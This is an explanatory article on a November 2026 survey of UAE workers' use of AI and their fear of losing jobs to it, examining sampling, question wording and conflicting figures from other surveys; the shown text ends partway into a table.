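# The November 2026 study of AI use and job fears among UAE workers

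## The November 2026 study and who it covers

On 5 November 2026, newspapers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a Persian Gulf country where most workers are foreign citizens, reported a survey of more than 5,000 residents. Of the employees surveyed, 85% used artificial intelligence (AI) at work and 67% feared losing their jobs to it. Many respondents also used AI for help with their health and with choosing investments.

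The newspapers did not define "AI". In an office in 2025 or 2026, the term would usually mean generative AI, which is software, such as a chatbot, that produces text, images or code on request. But a respondent could equally have been thinking of a translation app.

Other surveys of UAE workers have produced very different numbers. Pereira's *Only 23% of UAE workers fear AI, but office risks mount* reports that the recruitment firm Michael Page found a level of fear about a third as high as in the November survey. Because the results vary so much, it is important to know who answered the November survey and what group each percentage describes.

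### Who ran it

The English-language daily The National was the first to report the study. Its article, *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers* (Abigael, 2026), described a survey of more than 5,000 UAE residents, many of whom used AI for health and investment advice. Later that day, the Arabic daily Al Bayan named the organisation behind the figures. Its article, *أوليفر وايمان* (2026), said they were the UAE results of "300,000 Voices", a report by the Oliver Wyman Forum, the think tank of the management consultancy Oliver Wyman, and gave the exact number of UAE participants as 5,285. The two newspapers were almost certainly describing the same survey, because the date, the 85%, the sample size and the findings on health and investment all match. By 10 November, Sirajlive (2026), the website of the newspaper Siraj Daily, had also reported the figures in Malayalam, the language of the Indian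 state of Kerala, with both percentages in the headline.

The last sentence of Al Bayan's article contains the words "this press release", so the paper seems to have printed Oliver Wyman's text nearly unchanged. Al Bayan mentions no outside sponsor, and Oliver Wyman, which sells companies advice on AI and managing staff, probably paid for the study itself. The consultancy's role means that a press office chose which numbers to publish from a very long questionnaire, but it is no reason to think those numbers are wrong.

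The UAE results come from a five-year research programme with about 300,000 participants in 20 markets. Its questions covered six areas: values and identity, workforce and skills, AI and technology, health, money, and consumer behaviour. Jobs and AI were a small part of the programme. The average market supplied about 15,000 participants, so the UAE's sample of 5,285 is small for the programme, though larger than those in most surveys of UAE workers.

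### What the figures describe

A percentage needs a base, the group of people of whom it is a share, and the base changes from line to line in Al Bayan's article. These are the findings that concern AI:

| Finding | UAE figure | Base | Global figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their daily tasks at work | 85% | employees | not given |
| Fear losing their job because of AI | 67% | employees | not given |
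| Report higher productivity | 56% | users of AI at work | not given |
| Report a better balance of work and private life | 54% | apparently users of AI at work | not given |
| Think their company has explained its plans for AI and kept staff informed | 26% and 6% | executives and frontline employees | not given |
| Use AI for health care | 80% | unclear | 65% |
| Use AI to support investment choices | 64% and 65% | participants on low and on high incomes | not given |
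| Use AI to find out about and buy products | 78% | apparently consumers | not given |

Both headline numbers describe employees, but the 5,285 participants presumably included people without jobs, such as students, retired people and spouses at home. The usual summary ("5,000 residents, 85% use AI at work") therefore combines the full sample size with a percentage of a smaller group, whose size nobody has published.

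The meaning of other figures also depends on which group is being counted. The 56% who report higher productivity are a share of those who use AI. If those users are the 85%, the 56% comes to only about 48% of all employees. The base for the 80% health care figure is less clear. Al Bayan writes "80% of them" just after mentioning frontline employees and executives. "Them" probably means all participants, but it could mean only those two groups.

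As the last column shows, Al Bayan's article gives a global figure for eight findings, but not for the 85% or the 67%. It reports that 54% of UAE participants want to own a business, against 28% of people elsewhere. Without a global figure for the 67%, readers can't tell whether UAE participants fear AI more or less than people elsewhere.

Three quarters of UAE employees were satisfied with their jobs, compared with 66% globally, although only 25% felt fulfilled in their roles. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 73% were confident about their company's future, and 60% would put faster promotion and financial independence ahead of work-life balance. The fear of AI therefore exists in a workforce that is mostly satisfied with its jobs and whose youngest members mostly expect their employers to do well. One possible source of the fear is that management says too little about AI. Only 6%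 of frontline employees and about one in four executives thought their company had set out its plans for AI and kept them up to date.

### When people answered, and what is still unknown

"November 2026" is the date of the press release. Oliver Wyman collected the UAE answers in several rounds, including an extra one in April 2026, but Al Bayan notes that most of the figures come from the 2025 rounds. Its article doesn't identify the newer ones. The 85% and 67% figures are therefore most likely from 2025, which would make them ten to twenty-two months old when they were published, and that is old for data on AI at work.

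The rounds also make it unclear how many people the 67% is based on. If Oliver Wyman asked about job loss in only one round, the figure could rest on a thousand people or so. If it asked in every round and pooled the answers, the figure is an average over a period of rapid change. To use invented numbers, two rounds of equal size with results of 75% in early 2025 and 95% in April 2026 would average 85%, which matches neither round.

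Al Bayan's article does not state how Oliver Wyman recruited participants, which languages it offered them, whether it weighted the answers, or how it worded the questions. Anyone judging the survey would want these details, and the full report may contain them. Other pollsters put such details on the first page. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), a study of British attitudes by the Policy Institute at King's College London, begins with the name of the fieldwork company (Opinium), the dates (16 to 29 April 2026), the four groups surveyed, and the traits Opinium used to weight its sample of 1,000 university students.

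Both headline numbers are hard to interpret without the exact wording of the questions. Al Bayan reports, in Arabic, that employees use AI "in performing their daily tasks", which could describe someone who opens a chatbot every day or someone who has occasionally used one for an ordinary piece of work. Surveys about fear commonly offer a scale from "not at all worried" to "very worried" and then combine several of the answers into one figure. If the 67% was calculated this way, most of those people could be only slightly worried, or most could be very worried.

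### Who works in the UAE

Recruitment and language matter more in the UAE than in most countries because its workforce is so mixed. By most estimates, close to nine in ten residents are foreign citizens. Most employed Emiratis work in government, although the state has been pressing private firms to hire more of them, a policy called Emiratisation. Private-sector workers are mostly foreigners, and most of these foreigners hold residence permits that depend on having a job. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE) regulates their employment.

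That foreign majority ranges from bankers, engineers, nurses and accountants to people who pour concrete, clean offices, drive taxis and deliver food. Private households also employ many nannies, cooks, cleaners and drivers, nearly all of them foreign. A housemaid in Sharjah and an analyst in Dubai's financial district are both UAE workers, but the same online questionnaire seems unlikely to reach both.

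AI affects these jobs unevenly. Dawoud and Habashy (2026), in *The Emerging ‘Hybrid Professional’*, broke 23,739 UAE job postings down into tasks and estimated how far generative AI could automate them. Clerical support work scored 53.8%, a level they associate with a high risk of substitution, while manual jobs remained insulated. Even this sample probably overrepresents office work, since agencies recruit many labourers and domestic workers abroad without a public posting. A survey that reaches mostly clerks and professionals will find more AI use than one that includes construction workers in proportion to their numbers.

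Al Bayan's article does not break down the November survey's participants by nationality, sector or occupation. Comparing them with this workforce would require that breakdown and current official counts of the same groups.

### Chance error and the larger problem of coverage

News stories about polls often mention a margin of error, the range within which chance alone would move the result of a random sample. At the usual 95% level of confidence it is

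margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who answered. For 85% of 5,000 people the square root comes to about 0.005, and the margin to about 1 percentage point. If only half of the participants were employees, n falls to 2,500. If the question went out in a single round, it might be 1,000.

| Employees who answered | Margin on 85% | Margin on 67% |
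|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.3 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.4 points | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points |

Even the last row is reassuring. If chance were the only source of error, one could say with some confidence that between 83% and 87% of employees use AI at work and that roughly two in three fear for their jobs.

But the formula assumes that every worker in the country had a known chance of being in the sample. Surveys that companies commission in many countries at once usually draw on opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer online questionnaires for points or small payments. Whether Oliver Wyman used such a panel is one of the missing facts, though it would be the normal choice. People who never join a panel have no chance of being selected, and the margin of error does not account for that.

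An invented example gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose that 40% of a country's workers are office staff, of whom 85% use AI, and that 30% of all the other workers use it. The true national figure is then

0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 30% = 52%.

A survey that reached only office staff would produce a figure of 85%, with a margin of error of 1 point, but that figure would be 33 points too high for the workforce as a whole. Interviewing ten times as many office staff would shrink the margin of error to about a third of a point but would not reduce the 33-point error.

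Even if every office worker in the same invented country used AI at work, three quarters of its labourers, drivers and cleaners would also have to use it for the 85% figure to be true of all workers.

Pollsters' standard remedy is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population on known traits. If an online panel in the invented country yields 80% office staff and 20% others, the raw result is 74%. Analysts who know that the real split is 40 to 60 can count each office worker as half a person and each of the others as three, which brings the result down to the correct figure of 52%. Weighting this uneven reduces precision. By the usual approximation, 5,000 answers weighted this way are only as precise as about 2,500 unweighted ones.

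That correction works only if the cleaners and drivers on the panel use AI no more than cleaners and drivers in general, which is doubtful. People who answer surveys on their phones for rewards are at ease with apps, read the language of the questionnaire and have some free time. If 60% of the cleaners and drivers on the panel used AI at work, against 30% of those who never joined, the weighted figure would be 70%, still 18 points too high, and checking the sample's age, sex or occupation would not reveal the error. Weighting also cannot correct for groups missing from the panel altogether. Likely candidates are domestic workers and labourers who read Bengali or Malayalam but neither English nor Arabic.

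Another survey of UAE workers had a similarly lopsided sample. In PwC's *Middle East Workforce Hopes and Fears Survey 2025*, 48% of the UAE respondents held managerial roles. No country's workforce is half managers, and the UAE's includes many construction workers. PwC's survey does not show who was in Oliver Wyman's sample, but both consultancies surveyed employees in the same labour market, so whatever kept labourers out of one survey may well have kept them out of the other.

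Oliver Wyman's results give mixed evidence about which workers the study covered. The separate figure for frontline employees shows that the sample extended beyond head offices, since consultants generally use "frontline" for staff such as shop workers, drivers and nurses. The number of frontline employees surveyed is unknown. Al Bayan calls the people behind the 85% and 67% figures *muwazzafin*, which in ordinary Arabic suggests salaried staff; a labourer would more naturally be called an *amil*. The National's headline calls them "workers", which sounds broader because the English word covers everyone who works. A translator's word choice is weak evidence, though, particularly as Al Bayan also uses *muwazzafin* for the frontline employees.

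Of the eight findings with a global figure, the UAE is higher on seven: the importance of feeling safe (70% against 57%), the priority given to achievement (59% against 40%), the wish to own a business, satisfaction at work, AI for health care, share ownership among people on low incomes, and pressure to earn money as a proof of success (40% against 33%). The exception is loyalty to brands, at 35% against 47%. UAE residents may really be more ambitious and more anxious about security, as people who have moved abroad for work may well be. But a sample tilted towards young, online professionals would produce much the same pattern. So would a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which survey researchers find is stronger in some countries than in others. Any of these would raise the 85%, and probably the 67% as well.

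### Health and investment as a check

Two other surveys asked UAE residents about some of the same uses of AI outside work. The public relations firm Edelman interviewed people online in February and March 2026 and found that 59% of its UAE respondents used AI to manage their health, compared with 35% globally, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Most people in the UAE now use AI*. The bank HSBC surveyed 703 affluent investors in the UAE and found that 83% used AI for finance and investment decisions, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE investors lead world in AI use, HSBC Finds*.

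On health, Oliver Wyman's figure of 80% is 21 points above Edelman's. The global averages are even further apart, at 65% and 35%, so the difference is unlikely to come from something peculiar to the UAE sample. The two firms probably asked different things, since "using AI for health care purposes" can include asking a chatbot one question about a headache, while "managing" one's health suggests a habit. They also surveyed different lists of countries. The UAE is well above the average in both surveys, and that finding looks solid.

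The investment figures are a better guide to who took part. HSBC deliberately surveyed wealthy people, so its 83% should exceed a figure for the general public, and it does. Strangely, income makes little difference in Oliver Wyman's results, where 64% of low-income participants used AI to support investment choices, compared with 65% of high-income participants. Al Bayan adds that 48% of the low-income participants had money in the stock market, compared with 28% globally. The article gives no income threshold, and "low" may simply mean the bottom part of this sample. But a group in which nearly half own shares and almost two thirds consult AI about investing does not resemble the men in the UAE's labour camps, who send much of their pay home, or the women who clean its houses. If those are the poorest people Oliver Wyman reached, then the 85% and the 67% describe salaried residents with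 some savings and a good internet connection, and the study does not cover the rest of the workforce.

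## How AI use at work is measured

There is no agreed definition of "using AI at work", so the share of people who do it depends on the pollster's definition, even among salaried residents with a good internet connection. Most surveys rely on what respondents report doing with AI tools in their jobs, and each pollster decides how recently and how often they must have done it, with which tools and for what purpose.

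### What counts as use

In a hypothetical office of ten people, two use a chatbot every day, three use one a couple of times a month to draft letters, and two tried one in the spring but haven't used one since. One woman opens ChatGPT at her desk only to plan her holidays. One man has never opened a chatbot but reads foreign emails through the automatic translation in his mail program. The tenth person uses none of these tools.

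A pollster who counts daily users gets 20%. Counting everyone who uses a chatbot at least monthly gives 50%, and counting anyone who has used one for work in the past year gives 70%. Including private use during working hours would raise the figure to 80%, and also including AI built into ordinary software would raise it to 90%.

Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey counts people or companies. Al Bayan's *36 % نمو تبني المؤسسات للذكاء الاصطناعي في الإمارات سنوياً* (2026) reports that 72% of UAE companies had adopted AI, up from 53% a year earlier. The research firm Strand Partners produced the figures with the UAE government's AI Office and the cloud company Amazon Web Services. (The 36% in the headline is the relative growth; the rise is 19 percentage points.) A company counts as one adopter whether it has one AI user or a thousand daily users, so the 72% can't be converted into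 a share of workers.

Researchers can measure AI use by asking people or by looking at software records. People forget or overstate their use, and some in the UAE may want to look up to date because the government promotes AI heavily. But a questionnaire can pick up use that an employer's records miss, such as when someone pastes company accounts into a personal chatbot on a personal phone. According to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UAE fact sheet from the accounting and consulting firm, 56% admitted using AI at work in ways that broke their employer's policies.

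Records have the opposite weakness, because they can show that somebody opened ChatGPT but usually not whether it was for work. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI use inside organisations, recommends relying on records of what staff do with the deployed systems, gathered across all tools and the whole workforce. An employer could do that, but records for a whole country have to come from a company whose software runs on a large share of its computers. The UAE figure that newspapers quote most often comes from one such company, Microsoft.

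### Four surveys, four questions

The highest figure in circulation is 97%, the share of UAE respondents who used AI "for work, study, or personal purposes". KPMG (2025) published it in an October press release, based on a survey that the University of Melbourne designed and carried out. The figure includes people who use AI only outside work, such as a student who gets help with an essay or a pensioner who asks for a recipe.

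The same survey also had questions about work alone. KPMG reports on its fact sheet that about nine in ten UAE employees said their organisation used AI, and that about nine in ten said they intentionally used it at work themselves. The word "intentionally" is useful because it should exclude the man with the automatic translation and a delivery rider whose app uses machine learning to pick his next order. The question about intentional use is probably the closest published UAE question to Oliver Wyman's.

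It is less clear whom the Melbourne researchers surveyed. The fact sheet calls the respondents "Emiratis", which normally means UAE citizens, a small minority of the workforce. The press release attributes one of the same findings, on how people want AI regulated, to "UAE residents". Most likely the researchers surveyed residents and the fact sheet uses the wrong word, but anyone who read only the fact sheet would think the figures describe citizens.

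Middle East AI News reported that LinkedIn put AI use among UAE professionals at 80% in 2025, up from 56% in 2024 and second only to India. The article doesn't give the sample, the survey period or the question asked. The figure covers only "professionals", which excludes most of the people an online survey would struggle to reach, so it is best read as a figure for office workers. AI use did grow quickly, but a small change in the question's wording could account for much of the 24-point rise. In the imaginary office, asking about use in the past year instead of monthly use adds 20 points with no change in anyone's behaviour. Even among LinkedIn's respondents, 61% thought they were not yet getting the most out of AI at work.

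*Experienced professionals are UAE's most confident AI users at work* (Ghaith, 2026) reported a 2026 finding by the consultancy SixthFactor that 65.7% of UAE residents said AI tools improved their daily productivity. This is not a usage rate, because some non-users may think well of the tools and some users may find that the tools save them no time. Agreement was highest among residents earning at least 30,000 dirhams (about $8,200) a month, at 71.8%, and among those aged 35 to 44, at 70.9%.

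Productivity figures differ between surveys partly for the same reason as usage figures. PwC found that 83% of UAE employees reported higher productivity from AI, compared with 56% in Oliver Wyman's survey. Only 72% of PwC's UAE respondents had used AI at work, so the 83% must be a share of users. As a share of all employees, the figures are roughly 60% for PwC and about 48% for Oliver Wyman, which narrows the gap from 27 points to 12.

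### PwC's two sets of averages

PwC's 72% is the most clearly defined of these figures: the share of employees who had used AI at work in the past 12 months. But PwC gives two different sets of benchmarks for what is supposedly the same measure. Its UAE edition compares the 72% with 70% for the Middle East and 54% for the world. *AI momentum grows as regional employees prioritise skills and job security*, PwC's regional page for the same survey, gives 75% and 69%.

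How UAE workers compare with others depends on the benchmark. They are slightly ahead of their region and 18 points ahead of the world on the first pair, but behind their region and only 3 points ahead of the world on the second.

Chance can't be the reason, because this is one survey and not two samples. Nor does it look as if PwC recalculated everything for a different set of respondents, because a question that has nothing to do with AI gives identical results in both places:

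| PwC's 2025 survey | Regional page: Middle East | Regional page: world | UAE edition: Middle East | UAE edition: world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned new skills in the past year | 69% | 56% | 69% | 56% |
| Used AI at work in the past 12 months | 75% | 69% | 70% | 54% |
| AI improved productivity | 82% | 77% | not given | 74% |

Only the AI rows differ. PwC may have calculated the regional page's percentages from a smaller group, for instance by leaving out people who answered "don't know" or who had said they were unfamiliar with AI. If the number of users stayed the same, the smaller group would have to be 54/69, or 78%, of the world sample and 70/75, or 93%, of the Middle Eastern one. That is plausible, since a region keen on AI would have fewer people to leave out. But it doesn't explain why the world figure for productivity moves from 74% to 77%, because that figure should be a share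 of users, who would be the same people in both publications. PwC may instead have drawn the two sets of numbers from different questions about AI and given them the same label. It doesn't explain the difference in either publication.

The country figures help to decide which pair to use. Middle East AI News' *Middle East workers lead the world on AI adoption at work* lists 72% for the UAE, 69% for Saudi Arabia and 69% for Qatar, which is consistent with a regional average of 70%. For the average to be 75%, the other countries in the survey would together have to be well above these three, which seems unlikely because these are the Gulf countries best known for enthusiasm about AI. So the UAE's 72% belongs with the 70% and the 54%.

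The article mixes the two sets. Its opening compares the Middle East's 75% with 69% globally, but a few lines later it compares the same 75% with 54%, which comes from the other set. This gives the region a lead of 21 points, when the lead is 6 points within the first set and 16 within the second.

PwC surveyed 1,286 employees across the region, so the number from the UAE must have been in the hundreds. If it was 400, the margin of error on the 72% would be about 4 points, and the UAE's 2-point lead over the regional average could be due to sampling error.

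### Microsoft's estimate from software records

Microsoft measures AI use without surveying people. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the UAE first in the world, with 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 having used a generative AI product during the quarter, up from 64.0% in the second half of 2025. The UAE's share rose to 73.3% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 64.3% in second-placed Singapore and 18.8% worldwide, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

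No company can observe 70% of a country using AI, so most of the work lies in getting from the computers that Microsoft can see to the people it can't. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which begins with a product of three terms:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

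The first term comes from Windows computers and tablets whose owners agreed to send Microsoft diagnostic data. The researchers looked for visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. They left out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, since someone who rarely uses the computer probably does most things on another device. For countries where unusually few people share their data, they mixed the national result with the world average. This correction would lower the UAE's figure, because the world average is much lower, so it can't explain why the UAE ranks first.

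For the second term, Misra and colleagues estimated the number of computers and tablets of all makes in the country, divided it by the number of working-age people, and rescaled the result to run from 0.1 to about 1. The third term accounts for phones, on the assumption that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic in general.

Many people use AI on both, and the last step tries to avoid counting them twice. Suppose that 45% of a population uses AI on a computer and 45% on a phone. The method treats the two habits as unrelated, so the expected overlap is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, and the total is

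45% + 45% − 20% = 70%.

People who use a chatbot on a laptop are far more likely than average to have it on a phone too. If the true overlap were 30%, the total would be 60%, so the estimate in this made-up example is 10 points too high. Misra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to cause a slight overestimate. Ten points is more than slight, though the real effect could be smaller.

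The device count may raise the UAE's figure further. Two engineers with two laptops each and two labourers with none average one device per person, the same as four people with one each. In a country with well-equipped offices and a large manual workforce, the average will therefore make computers seem more widely spread than they are. But the list of 19 tools leaves out AI built into a company's own software, so it misses some use at work.

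The UAE's lead probably isn't an artefact of how AI use is measured. AI use there was already at 59.4% in the first half of 2025, when Misra and colleagues found most rich countries between 25% and 45%. The World Bank, looking at ChatGPT alone, also placed the UAE in the global top ten, as Ata reports in *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*. The exact level of use is much less certain than a figure given to one decimal place suggests.

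The method doesn't separate work from private use or measure daily use, but news reports have described its results as if it did. Gulf News' *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace* described the 59.4% as people who use AI tools daily, under a headline about the workplace. The headline of Middle East AI News' *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage* also presents the 70.1% as workplace use, although the text below it correctly refers to the working-age population. The workplace claims seem to come from misreading "working age" as "at work".

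### Where the 85% falls

With the definitions side by side, the measurements look less contradictory:

| Source | Base | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | UAE respondents | AI for work, study or personal purposes | not stated | 97% |
| KPMG | employees | intentional use of AI at work | not stated | about 90% |
| Oliver Wyman | employees | AI in daily tasks at work | not stated | 85% |
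| LinkedIn | professionals | AI use | not stated | 80% |
| PwC | employees | AI at work | past 12 months | 72% |
| PwC | employees | generative AI | at least monthly | 44% |
| PwC | employees | AI | daily | 24% |
| SixthFactor | residents | belief that AI tools raise one's productivity | not applicable | 65.7% |
| Microsoft | people aged 15 to 64 | generative AI for any purpose, from software records | first quarter of 2026 | 70.1% |
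| Strand Partners | companies | the company has adopted AI | 2026 | 72% |

Four of the surveys in the table asked employed people roughly the same question, whether they use AI in their job, and none required more than one use in the past year. The results were 72% for PwC, 80% for LinkedIn, 85% for Oliver Wyman and nine in ten for KPMG. The Melbourne researchers collected the answers behind KPMG's figure between November 2024 and January 2025, probably before most of the answers in the other three surveys. Their result is still the highest, so growth over time can't explain the spread. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain most of it. Oliver Wyman's 85% is in the upper half of the range but isn't an outlier.

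PwC's result may be the lowest of the four because its question was the most specific. A respondent asked whether they used AI "at work" in the past 12 months has more chances to say no than one asked generally whether AI is part of their working life. PwC's survey may also have reached different people.

Microsoft's estimate puts a rough upper limit on the share of UAE employees who use AI at work, because everyone who does so is also an AI user. This calculation assumes, for illustration, that 80% of residents aged 15 to 64 have a job. If every AI user were employed and used it at work, the share among employees would be 59.4/80, or 74%, in the first half of 2025 and 64.0/80, or 80%, in the second half. The real share must have been lower, because some users are students or people at home, and some employees use AI only outside work.

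If Microsoft's numbers are about right, 85% is too high for all employees in 2025. AI inside company software, which Microsoft doesn't count, could close some of the gap. But Microsoft's figure is probably too high because of the double counting and the uneven spread of computers, and correcting it would widen the gap. More likely, the 85% describes the kind of worker who answers online surveys. It is quite believable for office staff, and may be an underestimate for them by late 2026, since Microsoft's figure rose by 14 points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

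### Occasional use, daily use and AI agents

Oliver Wyman's 85% is almost certainly not a share of daily users. In PwC's survey, done in the same country at around the same time, only 24% reported daily use, or one in three of those who had used AI at work in the past year.

The 72% of PwC's UAE respondents described in headlines as AI users include many who use AI only occasionally and would hardly miss it for a month. Just 44% of respondents used generative AI at least once a month. Another 28% used it less often or used only other kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts sales.

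PwC conducted its survey in 2025, and daily use has very likely grown since. Microsoft's 2026 figures don't show whether it has, because they count someone who opens a chatbot once in a quarter the same as someone who has one open all day.

*UAE among 'most ambitious' AI markets, new report highlights* (Combs, 2026) reports that more than half of UAE organisations have introduced AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. Six weeks later, *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (Combs, 2026) covered a comparison of eight countries that put the UAE among the leaders. Both results describe organisations, and neither gives the share of employees who work with an agent. As with the 72% of companies, an organisation may say yes after only one trial in one department. Many may be at that stage, because a study covered in TradeArabia's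 *UAE firms’ AI spending up, but execution gaps emerge* (2026) found a major disconnect between what UAE organisations spend on AI and what they manage to carry out.

Agents also make it harder to say who counts as an AI user. *Adoption Telemetry* points out that counting use from records assumes that a human starts each interaction, which is truer of some systems now called AI than of others. Suppose a manager sets up an agent that checks supplier invoices overnight. She would tell a pollster that she uses AI at work. The clerk who used to check the invoices, and now handles only the few that the agent rejects, might well say that he doesn't.

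## How fear of losing a job to AI is measured

Fear of AI is harder to measure than use of it. Software records can show that someone opened a chatbot, but the only evidence that someone fears AI is their answer to a question, and changing the question can change the answer a great deal. Recent figures for fear among workers in the UAE and its neighbours range from 23% to 67%.

### Four questions behind one word

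An imaginary accountant in Dubai, aged 57, plans to retire in three years. She thinks AI will probably eliminate her job within a decade, but this doesn't worry her because she will have left by then. She does worry about what AI will do to office jobs in general, because her daughter has just started in one. If someone asked her to pick the biggest problem with AI from a list, she would choose "wrong answers", because she has found several in her own spreadsheets.

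A worker could say no when asked whether she worries about losing her job to AI, but yes when asked whether AI is likely to eliminate it. She could also say yes to a question about AI and jobs in general, yet not choose job losses from a list of concerns. Press reports describe all four kinds of result as "fear" or "worry."

People are much more worried about jobs in general than about their own. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that in the British survey Opinium carried out in April 2026, 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but only 38% were worried that AI would replace them in their own job. Both figures come from the same survey of workers, so a difference in who took part can't explain the 31-point gap. The gap is smaller in GMB's *Half workers worried AI will take their job* (2026),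 a British trade union's poll of more than 5,000 workers, where 58% thought AI would take jobs in their workplace and 48% worried that it would take theirs.

Surveys that ask workers for their biggest concern tend to give lower figures. Acas, Britain's advisory service on workplace relations, had YouGov ask employees for their biggest concerns about the use of AI at work. Job losses came first, at 26%, ahead of errors at 17% and a lack of regulation at 15%. A worker who fears for her job but fears errors more may be missing from the 26%. In Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise*, the top three concerns about using AI at work were becoming dependent on it (42%), losing skills (35%) and failing to spot its mistakes (28%). Job loss wasn't among them, so either fewer than 28% chose it or the list didn't offer it.

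The options listed in a survey question strongly affect the answers. In an experiment after the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those given a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, while 35% of those who answered in their own words named it.

### Job insecurity in psychology

Psychologists have studied the fear of losing a job since the 1980s under the name "job insecurity". They distinguish cognitive job insecurity, the judgement that one may lose one's job, from affective job insecurity, the worry about losing it. A short questionnaire by the Belgian psychologist Hans De Witte includes both a cognitive item, "Chances are, I will soon lose my job", and an affective one, "I feel insecure about the future of my job".

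A person's judgement of how likely they are to lose their job is a forecast, which can be wrong. People who rate the loss as likely usually also score high on worry, but not always. An engineer with savings and two job offers may expect redundancy and hardly mind, while a receptionist who supports her parents may be very worried about a risk of one in fifty. Worry is generally the better guide to how people sleep and feel at work.

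In the Middle East, for example, a general question about concern and a question about losing one's job gave results 35 points apart in the same survey. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a competitor of Oliver Wyman, ran the survey in 2023 and has surveyed employees about AI every year since. *Middle East workers among the least worried about Generative AI* (2023), an article on Consultancy-me.com, reported that only one in four of the region's workers expressed concern about what generative AI might do to their workplaces, one of the lowest levels in the world. But BCG's *Unlocking AI at Work* described them as relatively concerned that AI would eliminate their jobs, and Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, later reported that 60% believed it would.

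Believing that AI can do one's work is also different from fearing that it will take one's job. BCG's 2026 survey covered four Gulf states, including the UAE. Dayanand reports in *AI could do half their job, 60% of GCC workers say* that 60% of staff without managerial duties thought AI agents could do at least half of their work within three years, but only 28% feared losing their jobs to AI. Many presumably expect to keep their jobs and use the time AI saves for something else.

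Some of what pollsters record as fear of AI may also be general job insecurity. The payroll company ADP asked workers in many countries whether they felt their job was secure, without tying the question to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that only 28% felt secure in the United States and 5% in Japan, and that the highest figure was 38%, in Nigeria. People who already feel insecure may readily agree when a pollster suggests AI as a cause.

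Psychologists also distinguish losing a job from losing valued parts of it, such as pay, status or prospects. The National's *UAE professionals fear AI could replace jobs* (2025) contains an interview with Sreejith NK, a content writer in Dubai whose employer had decided that AI could produce the text and a cheaper junior could check it. The company gave him a choice between finding another job and freelancing for it at half his salary, and he chose to freelance. A question only about losing one's job might miss a worker who fears an offer like that. He would be counted under a broader question, such as one in a 2025 British poll for the Trades Union Congress, in which 51% were concerned about the "impact" of AI and new technologies on their job, according to Personnel Today.

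### How wording moves the result

A longer time horizon makes losing a job more likely, by simple arithmetic. Suppose an office worker believes there is a 7% chance each year that AI will eliminate his job. The chance that it happens within n years is then

1 − 0.93ⁿ,

which is 7% for one year, 20% for three years and 52% for ten. Asked about next year, he should answer "unlikely". Asked about the next decade, he should answer "probably", and he hasn't changed his mind about anything. Worry need not grow in the same way, because people often worry less about distant events, so the horizon probably matters more for judgements than for feelings.

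Pollsters also have to decide which answers to add together. In King's College London's survey, 38% were worried about their own job, including 16% who were very worried, and a headline writer could have used either number.

How a survey treats "don't know" answers can matter as much. In slides on its 2025 survey, BCG reported that 41% of respondents worldwide feared losing their jobs to generative AI over the next ten years. According to the slide's small print, BCG counted people who thought their job would "certainly" or "probably" disappear and excluded everyone who answered "I don't know". The figure measures cognitive job insecurity over a long horizon, so an accountant who expects the job to disappear but plans to be retired by then counts as fearful. In its press release on the survey, BCG (2025) called the same 41% "worried".

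Leaving out undecided respondents can make fear of job loss look more common. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the communications firm duke+mir and YouGov surveyed about 1,000 UAE residents. Webster reported in *Rise of AI creates job worries, UAE survey finds* that 55% worried that AI or robots would replace them in their roles by 2033, 24% were unsure and 21% were not afraid. Excluding the unsure group would have raised the worried share by 17 points, to 72% (55/76).

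When a survey asks people whether they agree with a statement, some will agree whatever it says. In the 1970s the American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser randomly split a sample in half and gave the two halves opposite statements about crime. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and about 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Those add up to 117%, so roughly one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

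Something similar may have happened in the British survey on AI. Only 17% of the public thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, but 25% agreed with a much stronger claim, a World Economic Forum prediction that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. Some people may have agreed because the prediction was already worded for them and came from a well-known organisation, although employers agreed with the two claims at almost the same rate (48% and 47%).

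Earlier questions also affect how people answer later ones. In December 2008, Pew asked Americans whether they were satisfied with how things were going in the country. Of those who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who hadn't. Oliver Wyman's long questionnaire covered both AI and work. If the question about job loss came right after several questions about what AI can do, more people would have been thinking of a reason to worry when they answered it.

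These American experiments were not about AI, and their effects ranged from 10 to 23 points. No single effect of that size would account for the difference between 23% and 67%, but one survey can contain several.

### The figures for the UAE and the Gulf

| Pollster | Results published | Respondents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| duke+mir and YouGov | February 2023 | about 1,000 UAE residents | worry that AI or robots will replace them in their role by 2033 | 55% |
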